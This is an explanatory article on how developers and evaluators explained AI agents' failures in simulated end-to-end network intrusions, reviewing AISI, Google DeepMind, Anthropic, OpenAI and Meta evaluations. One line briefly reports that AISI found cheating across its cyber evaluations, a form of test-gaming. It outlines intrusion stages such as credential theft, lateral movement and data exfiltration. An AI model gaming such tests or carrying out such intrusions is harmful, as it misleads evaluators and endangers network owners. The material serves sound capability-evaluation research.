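# Why AI agents failed end-to-end network intrusions: the explanations developers published

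## What an end-to-end intrusion test measures, and what counts as explaining a failure

In an end-to-end intrusion test, an AI agent attacks a simulated computer network, called a cyber range. The agent must carry the attack across several connected machines, from the first scan to a final goal such as copying out protected data. Developers and government institutes run these tests to find out how much a model could contribute to real cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an agent a task on one of its ranges and leaves it to work alone over many steps. Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), an older and usually smaller kind of test, are security puzzles that an agent solves by finding a hidden string, the flag.

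Through 2025, agents with ordinary tools nearly always failed the end-to-end version, but the best ones no longer do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concerns Zero Energy, a company network with no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all 12 attempts.

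When earlier models failed, their developers often published a reason, and it matters whether that reason was right. If an agent fails only because it loses track of passwords, a better note-taking tool could make a harmless model dangerous, but the tool would change very little if the agent has no idea how to attack the target server.

### One intrusion, step by step

In 2017 attackers stole data from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In *Incalmo* (2025), Singer, Lucas and colleagues built a simulated network based on that breach. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 attack it using a toolkit that turned the model's plans into working commands.

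The agent began with reconnaissance, scanning the outward-facing network and finding web servers with a known weakness. It took over one server, found that it gave no route further into the network, and took over another. It found credentials stored in plain text in the second server's files and used them to get into the database machines deeper in the network, a step called lateral movement. For each of the 48 databases, it then copied the data to the web server and downloaded it from there.

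*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard scheme that divides a cyberattack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the attack), delivery, exploitation (using the weakness), installation, command and control (keeping a channel open to the captured machine) and actions on objectives. On a network of many machines, an attacker may repeat several of these stages at each new machine, so an intrusion can take many more than seven steps. AISI divides the attack on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

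The model only produces text, so software called a scaffold connects it to the network. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the context (the text that the model can read), and the model reads the result and decides what to do next. This loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, stops on its own or hits a limit. The limits vary widely. Google DeepMind allowed 30 commands per challenge, while AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Unless the scaffold keeps separate records, everything the agent has learned about the network has to stay in the context, which grows with each command.

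### What the score leaves out

Rodriguez and colleagues count a challenge as solved if the flag appears in a command, in its output or in the model's own text. Singer and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent captures at least one key asset, such as records from one database. Both rules give a zero to a run that never got past the first scan and to one that failed at the final copy. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents break down on long tasks, criticizes aggregate success rates for the same reason. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) recovers some of the lost detail with a separate category for "almost-there" attacks, which nearly succeeded but failed because of a trivial mistake.

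Counting completed steps also measures partial progress. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished, so counting only full solves would give it the same score as a model that completed no steps.

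Explaining a failed run requires knowing where it stopped. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. A failure early in the chain also leaves no evidence about how the agent would have handled the later steps. Singer and colleagues point out that when an exploit fails, the agent doesn't get into that machine and can't discover the weaknesses that lie beyond it.

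Scores on isolated skills and whole attacks are comparable only if they use the same scoring rule. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once and averaged 59% on end-to-end scenarios. Some of that gap may come from counting a challenge as solved after a single success, since an agent that solves a task half the time will solve it at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time.

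### The arithmetic of chains

Suppose an attack needs ten steps and one failure ends the run. An agent that has a 90% chance of success at each step has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of completing the attack. At 99% per step, the chance of completing it rises to 90%. Over 32 steps, the 90% agent would finish 3% of its runs and the 99% agent would finish 72%. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the longest chain it completes with probability *s* has ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a 50% chance of completion, that is between six and seven steps at 90% per step and about 69 steps at 99%.

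An agent can get a low end-to-end score without being weak at any one step. If it succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, it completes about 35% of its runs, the same as an agent that performs nine steps perfectly and succeeds at the other 35% of the time. The two agents need different repairs. Perfecting the weak step would raise the second agent's score from 35% to 100%, while perfecting any one step would raise the first agent's to only 39%. Counting where runs stopped would also mislead, because fewer runs reach the later steps. For the first agent, 10% of all runs fail at step one and about 4% at step ten, although the steps are equally hard.

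*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states that the formula assumes each step has the same chance of success, the steps are independent, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Real models break these assumptions. In the Equifax run above, for example, the agent recovered from a dead end.

Researchers disagree about how an agent's risk of failure changes during a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that results from the evaluation organisation METR fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. This would mean that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) suggests that agents instead get worse, with average accuracy per step dropping from 0.58 in the first third of long runs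 to 0.44 in the last third.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why plots of success against task length cannot establish whether risk falls during a task. If each task carries a constant risk but some tasks are riskier than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the safer ones, and the pooled curve will look as though risk declines within a task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of falling risk, though the method relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model", which seems about right because it gives a baseline score to compare results against before attributing failures to a particular skill.

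### Rival explanations of a failed run

Quite different things can produce the same zero:

- The model may lack a piece of knowledge, say that a certain version of a server program has a hole in it.
- It may know the right attack and execute it badly. One wrong option in a command is enough.
- It may plan poorly and do competent work on machines that lead nowhere.
- It may lose state, meaning its record of machines found, credentials held, footholds open and steps tried. A clue from one machine may start to matter only after several commands on another, Singer and colleagues observe, and by then other output can have buried it.
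- The run may be too short. Mythos Preview was still gaining steps as its budget approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected more gains beyond that.
- The scaffold may supply poor tools. Anthropic, which took part in the Incalmo research, reports almost complete failure without the toolkit and much better results with it.
- The model may refuse, or a safeguard may block it. Singer and colleagues could not evaluate OpenAI's "o" models or GPT-5 at all, because a safeguard on the public interface stopped them from carrying out attacks.
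- The test may be broken. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs on Zero Energy before an unrelated infrastructure problem halted the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI's Most Challenging Cyber* (2026) reports. Faults can flatter a model too: a setup error on the same range gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

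These explanations overlap. An agent that forgets its scan results will scan again, use up its allowed commands and stop, and a reader of the log could fairly attribute the failure to either "lost state" or "too few commands".

It is also easy to blame the model for something the software did. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied failures of systems in which several agents share a question-answering or programming task; none of the tasks involved hacking. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators had blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs.

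### Description, cause and counterfactual

If an agent sends the same scan forty times, "it repeated commands" is a description, which anyone with the transcript can check. "It repeated them because it had lost track of the results" is a causal explanation. "It would have succeeded with a better memory" is a counterfactual, a claim about a run that never took place. Published diagnoses mix the three freely. Rodriguez and colleagues' remark that models got stuck in loops trying minor variations is a description, although a reader may well infer from it that memory was the problem.

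Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that failures described the same way can have different causes. They used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs back to the point where the error entered, and 33 of the runs showed repeated steps. In 17 of these, the error began with a wrong decision that the agent made despite having adequate information. In 7 it began with a fabricated fact or result, and in 6 with an observation that the agent had misread or dropped. Better memory would not obviously help with the 17 wrong decisions, and neither would a rule against repetition. In one system, a loop detector fired and the agents changed their next action, but they kept the belief behind the loop, and the loop came back in another form. Nobody has yet checked the model's tracing against human annotators, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

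*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise counterfactual definition of a decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Finding this error by reading logs is hard. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling 184 failure logs. Their labels were judgments about what would have happened if a mistake had been corrected, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of them. The best automated method of 2025 picked the right step 14.2% of the time.

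The alternative is to change part of a failed run and rerun it. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, re-executes everything after it and checks whether the run now succeeds. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples a step many times, because a model can behave differently each time and a single success may be luck. It also handles failures that require two mistakes. For example, an agent might drop a password from its notes and also fail to reopen the file that still contains it. Getting either step right would have saved the run, so neither mistake is the sole cause.

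Shah's method excludes real tools with side effects, however, and an intrusion consists almost entirely of using such tools. Replaying step 40 on a cyber range requires restoring every machine to its state after step 39. A cruder but more practical experiment is to give the agent a better memory, start from the beginning and compare success rates. This can confirm the counterfactual without establishing the cause, because a memory tool may also shorten the context or prompt the agent to plan.

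### Four questions for a published diagnosis

An explanation of a failure is more useful if it states how many runs contained the error. Without a count, "Models often repeated commands" could mean three runs in a hundred or ninety, and a vivid transcript is memorable in either case.

An explanation of failure is stronger if it compares failed runs with successful ones, because agents that succeed make mistakes too, and some of what looks fatal in a failed run may be routine. Wang and colleagues found evidence contradicting the agents' error in 72% of their failed runs, but they annotated no successful runs for comparison.

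An explanation for a failure is better supported if someone has tested it by altering the suspected cause. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but they say such judgements are no substitute for re-running the agents. An ablation, which removes one component of a system and measures what changes, is stronger evidence if the rest of the system and the budget stay the same.

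Results from later models can help test a diagnosis. This evidence is easy to get, since developers test new models anyway, but hard to interpret, because a new model usually differs from the old one in knowledge, planning and memory all at once. The useful cases are those where the error and the score don't improve together. If agents stop repeating commands and still fail, the repetition was probably a symptom of something else, while if they succeed despite still repeating commands, the repetition was not what held them back.

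## Google DeepMind's attack-chain evaluation and its account of failure

In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the framework that uses the seven-stage scheme described above. They tested it on one model, an experimental release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which failed most of the tests. They attributed the failures to syntax errors, generic strategies, and loops in which the model kept trying minor variations of the same thing. All three explanations sound plausible, but the paper discusses them only briefly because its main subject is where AI could make attacks cheaper.

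### From incident records to fifty challenges

The framework begins with records of attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued over 12,000 of them, in 20 countries, according to *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025). From these records the team picked seven common and damaging types of attack. Three are phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service until it stops working). The other four are man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties; SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields; cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page that then runs in visitors' browsers; and zero-day attacks, which exploit a weakness that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

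The team then looked for bottlenecks in the attack types, meaning stages that have been costly for human attackers because they take ingenuity, slow manual work or specialised skill. In a zero-day attack, the obvious bottleneck is finding the unknown weakness, which requires deep expertise and a lot of time. In phishing, one bottleneck is gathering information about the target. The team asked how much AI might reduce the cost of each bottleneck. A model that automates a costly stage could make attacks practical that were previously too expensive, while one that speeds up a low-cost stage changes little.

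Google DeepMind's team identified the bottlenecks before it designed the tests, based on what each stage of an attack costs humans. A bottleneck is therefore not necessarily a stage where the model failed, although SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Framework to Exploit AI’s Cyber Weaknesses* describes the framework as highlighting the areas where AI is weakest. A model may get through a stage that humans find expensive, or fail at one that they find trivial.

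Pattern Labs, an outside company, worked with DeepMind to write 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. Public challenges would have been a poorer test, since a model's training data may have included their solutions. In some of the new challenges, the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a single service or machine. In others, it must complete a task on a machine without setting off a detector. Still others are simulated networks, where the agent has a broader objective and must combine several skills.

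Experts sorted the challenges by the skill a human attacker would need. Two are "strawman" challenges that test little more than whether the model can follow instructions. Another 8 are easy, 28 are medium and take several steps, and 12 are hard and require the attacker to combine several insights. The evaluation then uses the scores in a chart of attack types against attack stages, which marks where AI might reduce the resources an attacker needs.

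### What Gemini 2.0 Flash solved

The agent had 30 turns per challenge and could run one shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) per turn. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both strawman challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The agent made repeated attempts at challenges, and one it solved in only 5% of attempts still counts as solved.

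Rodriguez and colleagues also report the share solved for each group of skills, and for two of the groups they suggest a reason.

| Skill | Share solved | Count that fits | Reason suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% | 6 of 15 | Less need for long sequences of perfect syntax |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | None |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 | None |
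| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 | Reliance on generic strategies |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts in the third column are reconstructed from them. If each challenge belongs to only one group, these are the only whole numbers that match all four percentages and add up to 11 solved out of 50. The scores for reconnaissance and exploitation each come from a single solved challenge, and solving one more exploitation challenge would have doubled that group's score.

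The 40% score for operational security reflects the agent's performance on two tasks more than a general ability to stay hidden. A longer version of the paper lists success rates for nine solved challenges, excluding the two strawman ones. Six of the nine involve avoiding detection, and all six are variants of either searching a large file system for the flag or encrypting a large file system. The agent succeeded about half the time in the two variants where it faced one kind of detector and could see how that detector worked. In the other four, it succeeded in 5% or 10% of attempts.

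In the same list, challenges that were easier for humans were not always easier for the agent. Its best result was 66%, on a medium challenge that involved a known type of weakness in a small web server package. It scored between 40% and 50% on every easy challenge.

### Two versions of the explanation

The longer version of the paper is probably the earlier one. Its text gives the number of solved challenges as 12, including six easy and no hard ones, but its list supports the shorter version's count of 11. The passage on failures also differs between the two versions.

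In the longer version, the most common failures fall into two groups. One is a lack of "long-range syntactic accuracy". The model often used the wrong option for a command-line tool or invented a parameter, and the more commands a goal required, the more likely it was to get one wrong. The other is weak strategic reasoning. The model tended to fall back on generic attack strategies, or "in some cases" got stuck in a loop of subtle variants of the same strategy. Rodriguez and colleagues write that this "can help explain" the low scores on harder challenges, which require creativity.

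The shorter version gives the same diagnoses with less caution. It drops the qualification "in some cases" from its description of the loops. It says weak strategy is "hindering performance", where the longer version says it "can help explain" the low scores. It also refers to "models" instead of "the model", although the results still come only from Gemini 2.0 Flash. These changes look like ordinary trimming for length, but they make the causal claim firmer than the experiment supports, and the shorter version adds no new evidence for it.

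### Counts, comparisons and experiments

Neither version gives a count for any of the three errors. The longer one reports that 209 of 1,270 runs succeeded, which leaves 1,061 failures. Loops could have appeared in a few of these or in most of them. In their account of the failures, Rodriguez and colleagues don't say how many transcripts they read or how they chose them.

Counting errors would have required deciding what qualifies as one. Trying five likely passwords in a row is a series of minor variations, but it may be the right thing to do. "Generic" is even harder to define, because a competent human also starts with standard moves. Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University partly avoided this problem by counting errors against a known solution. Pattern Labs' challenges presumably had intended solutions too, so a similar count seems possible.

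The agent solved the SQL injection challenge in 44% of attempts, with the same target and the same limit on commands each time, so the study could have compared failed attempts with successful ones. Rodriguez and colleagues don't say whether the failed attempts contained more syntax errors, for this challenge or any other.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare the agent's performance across groups of skills, which is the nearest the paper comes to testing the syntax explanation. If long sequences of commands are the problem, the agent should do better where it needs fewer of them. They suggest that this is one reason it scored highest on operational security. The result is consistent with the syntax explanation, but the groups differ in subject as well as length, and the paper has no figures for how many commands each group required or how often the agent mistyped one. The agent may have been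 better at searching and encrypting files than at breaking into web servers.

The evidence for weak strategy is similarly incomplete. Scores fall as the challenges get harder, from half of the easy ones to a seventh of the medium ones and a twelfth of the hard ones. A model that lacks creativity would produce this pattern, but so would one that has plenty of ideas and makes a mistake somewhere in every long attempt, because the harder challenges also take more steps.

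DeepMind ran no experiment that removed any of the suspected causes. It could have given the agent a tool that checked a command's options without using up a turn, or blocked commands that were nearly identical to earlier ones. It could also have told the agent what kind of weakness to look for, which would show whether the agent could carry out a strategy someone else had chosen. Neither version of the paper compares results under different scaffolds (the software around the model), so it's impossible to tell how much the scaffold contributed to the failures.

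Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a later scaffold that addresses one source of syntax errors. The software returns malformed tool calls to the model, which has up to five attempts to get each one right before the step fails. This wouldn't catch a well-formed command with the wrong option, which is the mistake Rodriguez and colleagues describe. The report doesn't compare runs with and without the retries.

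The same report describes automated checks of transcripts for 12 kinds of failure, including hallucinations and problems with tool calls. DeepMind used these checks to find bugs in its tests, but the report doesn't give the number of transcripts in which each failure appeared. The same software could have counted failures across many transcripts, so by late 2025 these numbers would have taken fairly little work to produce.

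### The limit of 30 commands

The scaffold stopped a run only when the agent solved the challenge or had used all 30 commands. Barring crashes, every failed run therefore ended at that limit, which raises the question of whether more commands would have helped.

Suppose a challenge takes 20 useful commands and the agent is limited to 30. One loop of ten near-identical attempts would use up all its spare commands. With a limit of 60, the same loop would do little harm, provided that the agent eventually gave up on it.

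The limit also suggests a different reason why syntax errors would do more harm in long tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues' own reason, that more commands mean more chances to make a mistake, applies in full only if a single mistake ruins the run. Many syntax errors don't, because the tool prints an error message and the agent can correct the command at the cost of one turn. (Some are worse. A scan with the wrong option may run without complaint and miss the machine that matters.)

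If the agent loses a fifth of its 30 turns to errors that it then corrects, it has 24 useful commands left. That is enough for a challenge that takes 15 commands but not for one that takes 25. The agent would fail the longer challenge even though it is equally accurate on both and none of its errors was fatal. The scores would look much the same as if the errors had been fatal.

A higher limit would help distinguish these cases. Doubling the number of commands would rescue many runs if a typical mistake only wastes a turn, but few if it ruins the run. The higher limit would also help explain the loops, since an agent that has run out of ideas will use 30 extra commands to repeat itself, while one slowly working through its options may make progress.

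Rodriguez and colleagues report no runs with a limit other than 30 commands. Google DeepMind later listed a limit of 40 steps for its older models on these challenges, apparently including Gemini 2.0 Flash, but did not determine how much the extra steps contributed. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the step limit, allowed more attempts than most earlier models had received and added tools, and it warns that these changes rule out a strict comparison between models. Thirty commands seems tight for a challenge that takes several steps, so the limit probably contributed to the failures, but how much is unknown.

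### From single stages to whole intrusions

The two versions of the paper also draw different conclusions. In the longer one, Rodriguez and colleagues judge that the model cannot carry out an end-to-end attack. In the shorter one, they say only that the model lacks the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

The stronger claim was probably true of this model. An agent that can't exploit a weakness when the challenge points it at the right machine is very unlikely to manage it halfway through a longer attack. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the next generation of models, uses the same reasoning when it treats poor results on an older set of capture-the-flag challenges as ruling out full automation. This inference is imperfect because a real attacker can pick a target that suits the model and doesn't have to stop after 30 commands.

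Being able to do every part of an attack also doesn't show that an agent can complete the whole, since it may still be unable to put the parts together. Google DeepMind later described the 50 challenges as tests of "individual bottleneck tasks" and added a separate end-to-end set. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old set but none of the 13 in the end-to-end set.

For the same reason, the three diagnoses may leave out failures that occur between stages. An agent working on a single service has little opportunity to forget a password it found on another machine, or to abandon a foothold it will need later. Rodriguez and colleagues don't mention lost state among the common failures, but this doesn't show that Gemini 2.0 Flash was good at keeping track of state, because most of the challenges hardly tested that ability. The simulated networks could have tested it, but only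 one of the nine listed successes was on a simulated network, and it was an easy reconnaissance task that the agent completed in 40% of attempts.

### A framework for defenders

The diagnosis is thin, but explaining failures was not the framework's purpose. Flynn and colleagues say it is meant to help security experts decide which defences they need, and in what order, before attackers can make full use of AI. What matters for this is which stages AI could make cheaper for attackers. A security team can plan around the success rates for each stage without knowing why the model failed.

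Rodriguez and colleagues base their advice mainly on what the model did well, and not at all on the three diagnoses. Because the model scored highest on operational security, at 40%, they argue that AI could help attackers stay hidden and keep their access to a machine, and that existing tests neglect both. Relying on that score is also a problem, because the six solved challenges were so similar.

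SecurityWeek gives nearly the opposite advice based on the same results. It suggests that defenders try to break an attack at the stages where the model did badly, because attackers probably won't have had help from AI there. If the model did badly because it lacked the skill for reconnaissance, defenders could rely on that weakness until a better model came along. But they couldn't rely on it at all if the model just ran out of commands, since a real attacker can let the agent run for as long as it takes.

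## Short explanations in system cards, drawn from reading transcripts

Most developers explained their models' failures even more briefly than Google DeepMind did. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports how the model did in tests. In 2024 and 2025, the section on network attacks typically had a score and a sentence or two about what went wrong. These remarks seem to be impressions from reading transcripts of failed runs, but the developers don't say how they chose the transcripts or how many contained a given error.

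### Two remarks about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, covers two kinds of network test. Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), which also wrote Google DeepMind's challenges, helped design Anthropic's cyber tests and analyse the results.

In one kind of test, Claude attacked several connected machines with ordinary tools. Two of the four challenges were easy (less than three hours for an expert) and two were medium (three to five hours). Claude made 30 attempts at each challenge and solved none. Anthropic's explanation is that the model "struggles to chain multiple steps together independently". It adds that Claude might succeed with more detailed step-by-step guidance, but it reports no run that tested this.

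In the other kind of test, Claude attacked three ranges of 25 to 50 machines using Incalmo, the toolkit that turns a model's plans into working commands. It had five attempts at each range and completed two of the three at least once. Anthropic writes that the model tended to underperform on these ranges by "prematurely concluding tasks after partial data extraction".

These remarks are hard to reconcile if chaining steps is a single ability. The model couldn't chain steps on the four challenge networks, but it did so on networks of up to 48 machines once the toolkit wrote the low-level commands. Its failure on the four challenges was probably due at least partly to the difficulty of the individual steps.

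The remark about stopping early depends heavily on the scoring rule. Anthropic counted a run as successful only if Claude extracted all of the target data, so an agent that copied 47 of 48 databases and then stopped would score zero. Singer and colleagues count an attack as successful if it captures one key asset, so they would have recorded the same run as a success. "Stopped after partial extraction" is therefore close to a restatement of what failure meant in this test, and it doesn't explain why Claude stopped. Claude may have lost count of the databases, tried the remaining ones and failed, or decided that a sample was enough. A checklist would fix a lost count but wouldn't help if Claude couldn't break into the remaining machines.

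The remark is also based on very few runs. All five attempts at one range failed, and at least one attempt at each of the others succeeded, so between 5 and 13 of the 15 runs failed. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the failed runs ended early.

### What zero out of 30 rules out

An agent that fails 30 times could still succeed on a later attempt. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − *p*)^30. This is 21% for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time and 4% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit on *p*, about 9.5%.

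Claude's success rate per attempt could have been close to 10% on any one of the four network challenges. It can't plausibly have been that high on all four, because 120 failures in a row limit the average to about 2.5%. We can infer much less from the range that Claude never completed, since five failures are compatible with a success rate of 45%.

*ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's July 2025 system card for a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, reported that the model failed all 16 of its attempts at a two-machine range. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5* card reported that the same model had solved that range in 1 of 30 attempts, and attributed the change to the larger number of trials. That explanation is easy to believe, because an agent with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 in a row 58% of the time.

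An agent that sometimes completes a chain must have every skill the chain requires, so a diagnosis has to explain why it is unreliable. An agent that never completes the chain may be missing something altogether. Thirty attempts aren't always enough to tell the two apart, and the difference matters a good deal to an attacker who can afford to run the agent a hundred times.

### Meta's simulated ransomware attacks

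Meta had published similar remarks the year before. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had two sizes of Llama 3 carry out a simulated ransomware attack, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. The agent worked from a Linux machine with hacking tools installed and chose each command based on the previous output. Its target was one Windows server with known vulnerabilities, so the test covered several stages of an attack but not movement through a network.

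After 85 runs, Wan and colleagues commented on each stage:

- In reconnaissance, Llama 3 found open ports and services efficiently but couldn't use the information to get in.
- It sometimes identified a vulnerability, but struggled to choose and apply the right exploit.
- Its attempts to run exploits all failed.
- After exploitation, it showed "no capability in maintaining access" or affecting other machines.

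No exploit worked, so the agent never had any access to maintain. The remark about maintaining access is therefore not evidence of a separate weakness, and the runs don't show what the agent would have done with a captured machine.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the exploits failed because the model couldn't adapt to a changing environment and couldn't write a correct exploit command. Their summary instead emphasises weak strategic planning and reasoning. All of these may have contributed, but they need different remedies. Telling the model which exploit to use would have helped to distinguish between them.

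Without counts, the descriptions are also rather vague, and two different ones could fit the same runs. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* says Llama 3 "sometimes" identified vulnerabilities, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, says it was "moderately effective" at identifying them.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try advanced prompting, such as asking the model to write a plan before acting, and that a more elaborate scaffold might do better. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), a thesis on hacking agents, makes the same criticism, noting that other researchers had substantially beaten Meta's results on a different test, of finding software vulnerabilities, where Meta had also used minimal scaffolding. Some of the failures that Wan and colleagues attribute to Llama 3 may therefore be due to the software around it.

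### Remarks about single puzzles

Many of the remarks about failure in system cards concern capture-the-flag puzzles, most of which have a single target. They are easy to mistake for explanations of failed intrusions because they appear in the same chapter and also discuss strategy and exploration. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) has only remarks about these puzzles. OpenAI gave the model 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred puzzles, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The company wrote that o1 often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code, but sometimes carried out good ideas poorly.

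| Model | Type of puzzle | Solved at least once | Developer's remark on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Professional-level, mixed | 13% | Sometimes doesn't change a failing strategy, or misses a key insight |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Websites | 7 of 8 | General reasoning, more than knowledge of web attacks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cryptography | 3 of 4 | Falls back on weak brute force |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Programs on remote servers | 5 of 13 | Struggles with uninformative errors and with balancing depth against breadth |
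| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) | 0 of 4 | Manages only the most basic operations |

Sometimes the developer offers no explanation. In the *o3-mini system card*, OpenAI reports that the model solved 21% of the professional-level puzzles but doesn't comment on the other 79%.

Some of Claude's network runs may have ended at a step it couldn't have done even in isolation, so they don't necessarily show that it struggled to chain steps. An attack on a network can require several of the skills that the puzzles tested, and Claude failed more than half of the puzzles that involved breaking into a program on a remote server. To show that chaining was the problem, Anthropic would have had to test the steps of each network challenge separately and find that Claude could do them.

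The o1 remarks have a different weakness, which is that "misses a key insight" may partly describe a poor setup. METR adapted its scaffold to o1, tested the model on METR's own set of general tasks, and still estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for reasons that included the model misusing the tools provided. That figure doesn't carry over to OpenAI's puzzles, which used other software. But OpenAI thought that o1 scored below an earlier preview version largely because the preview was better at following instructions, which has little to do with insight into hacking. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, considered many of the scores too low to treat as a measure of what the model could do.

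### OpenAI's remarks about networks

OpenAI began testing models on ranges in April 2025, with its *o3 and o4-mini system card*. The harder range, Online Retailer, imitates a small online shop's network. The agent starts with control of one machine. It has to find a server that the shop uses to build software, take an administrator's password from it, log in to the shop's website, break into the web server and copy sensitive data from cloud storage. The easier range has two machines and ends with privilege escalation, which means turning limited access to a machine into full control.

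Neither o3 nor o4-mini solved either range unless OpenAI supplied partial solution code. OpenAI says only that its models "do not get very far" in the unaided runs on Online Retailer. On the other, easier range, o4-mini passed every milestone that OpenAI tracked but failed at the one remaining step, privilege escalation, so it also scored zero.

In the same card, Pattern Labs reports that o3 averaged 29% on its challenges that simulate network attacks. It says the model sometimes mistook tactical setbacks for serious failures and responded by changing its whole strategy. This is one of the more specific explanations in any of the cards, but the remark also applies to challenges about evading detection and finding vulnerabilities, and it isn't clear whether "the model" is o3 or o4-mini.

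By August 2025, OpenAI had five ranges. In the GPT-5 card, the main model, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of them unaided. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved the two-machine range twice in 30 attempts. OpenAI says gpt-5-thinking likely did worse because its runs were typically shorter.

This explanation is better than most because it compares a model that failed with one that did better, and because anyone with the logs can measure the length of a run, though OpenAI doesn't publish the lengths. The gap on the unaided runs could be luck, since if two successes fall at random among 60 runs, both will land with the same model about half the time. But the smaller model was also clearly better when OpenAI gave both models hints, so there probably was a real difference. Even so, the short runs may not have caused the failures. An agent that has run out of ideas will stop sooner, and making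 it continue wouldn't give it new ones.

Irregular's own article on GPT-5 mentions moments when the model identified the right path but didn't take it, sometimes because it didn't believe the path would work. This could be one reason the model stopped short, but the article doesn't count these moments or connect them with OpenAI's ranges.

### Four common explanations in the developers' own words

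The developers' remarks give less direct support than one might expect to the common explanations that intrusions fail because agents stall during reconnaissance, lose track of credentials, repeat commands or abandon machines they have already taken over.

The ChatGPT agent card has the clearest description of agents stalling after reconnaissance. OpenAI writes that unaided models found the software-building server and the web server at Online Retailer but "struggle to proceed beyond that". So they had done much of the scanning. Llama 3 likewise found its target's open services but couldn't use them. A better scanner wouldn't obviously have helped in either case.

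No developer here reports that an agent found a password and later lost track of it. OpenAI comes closest, reporting that its models occasionally found the username and password for the web server, but "without the login information they cannot use this". Since a username and password are login information, OpenAI probably means that the agents had the password but hadn't found the login page, which it mentions separately from the credentials. The nearest remark about tracking state more generally is Pattern Labs' comment that the model, either o3 or o4-mini, "failed to reliably recognize the progress it had made", though an agent can misjudge its progress without forgetting any steps.

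Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI don't mention repeated commands in their remarks on failure. OpenAI makes a related comment, that o1 sometimes "fail[ed] to pivot to a different strategy", but it's about single puzzles, and an agent can pursue one bad strategy for an hour without repeating a command. Google DeepMind's remark about loops of minor variations is still the clearest statement that agents failed by repeating themselves, though most of the challenges Google DeepMind used weren't whole intrusions either.

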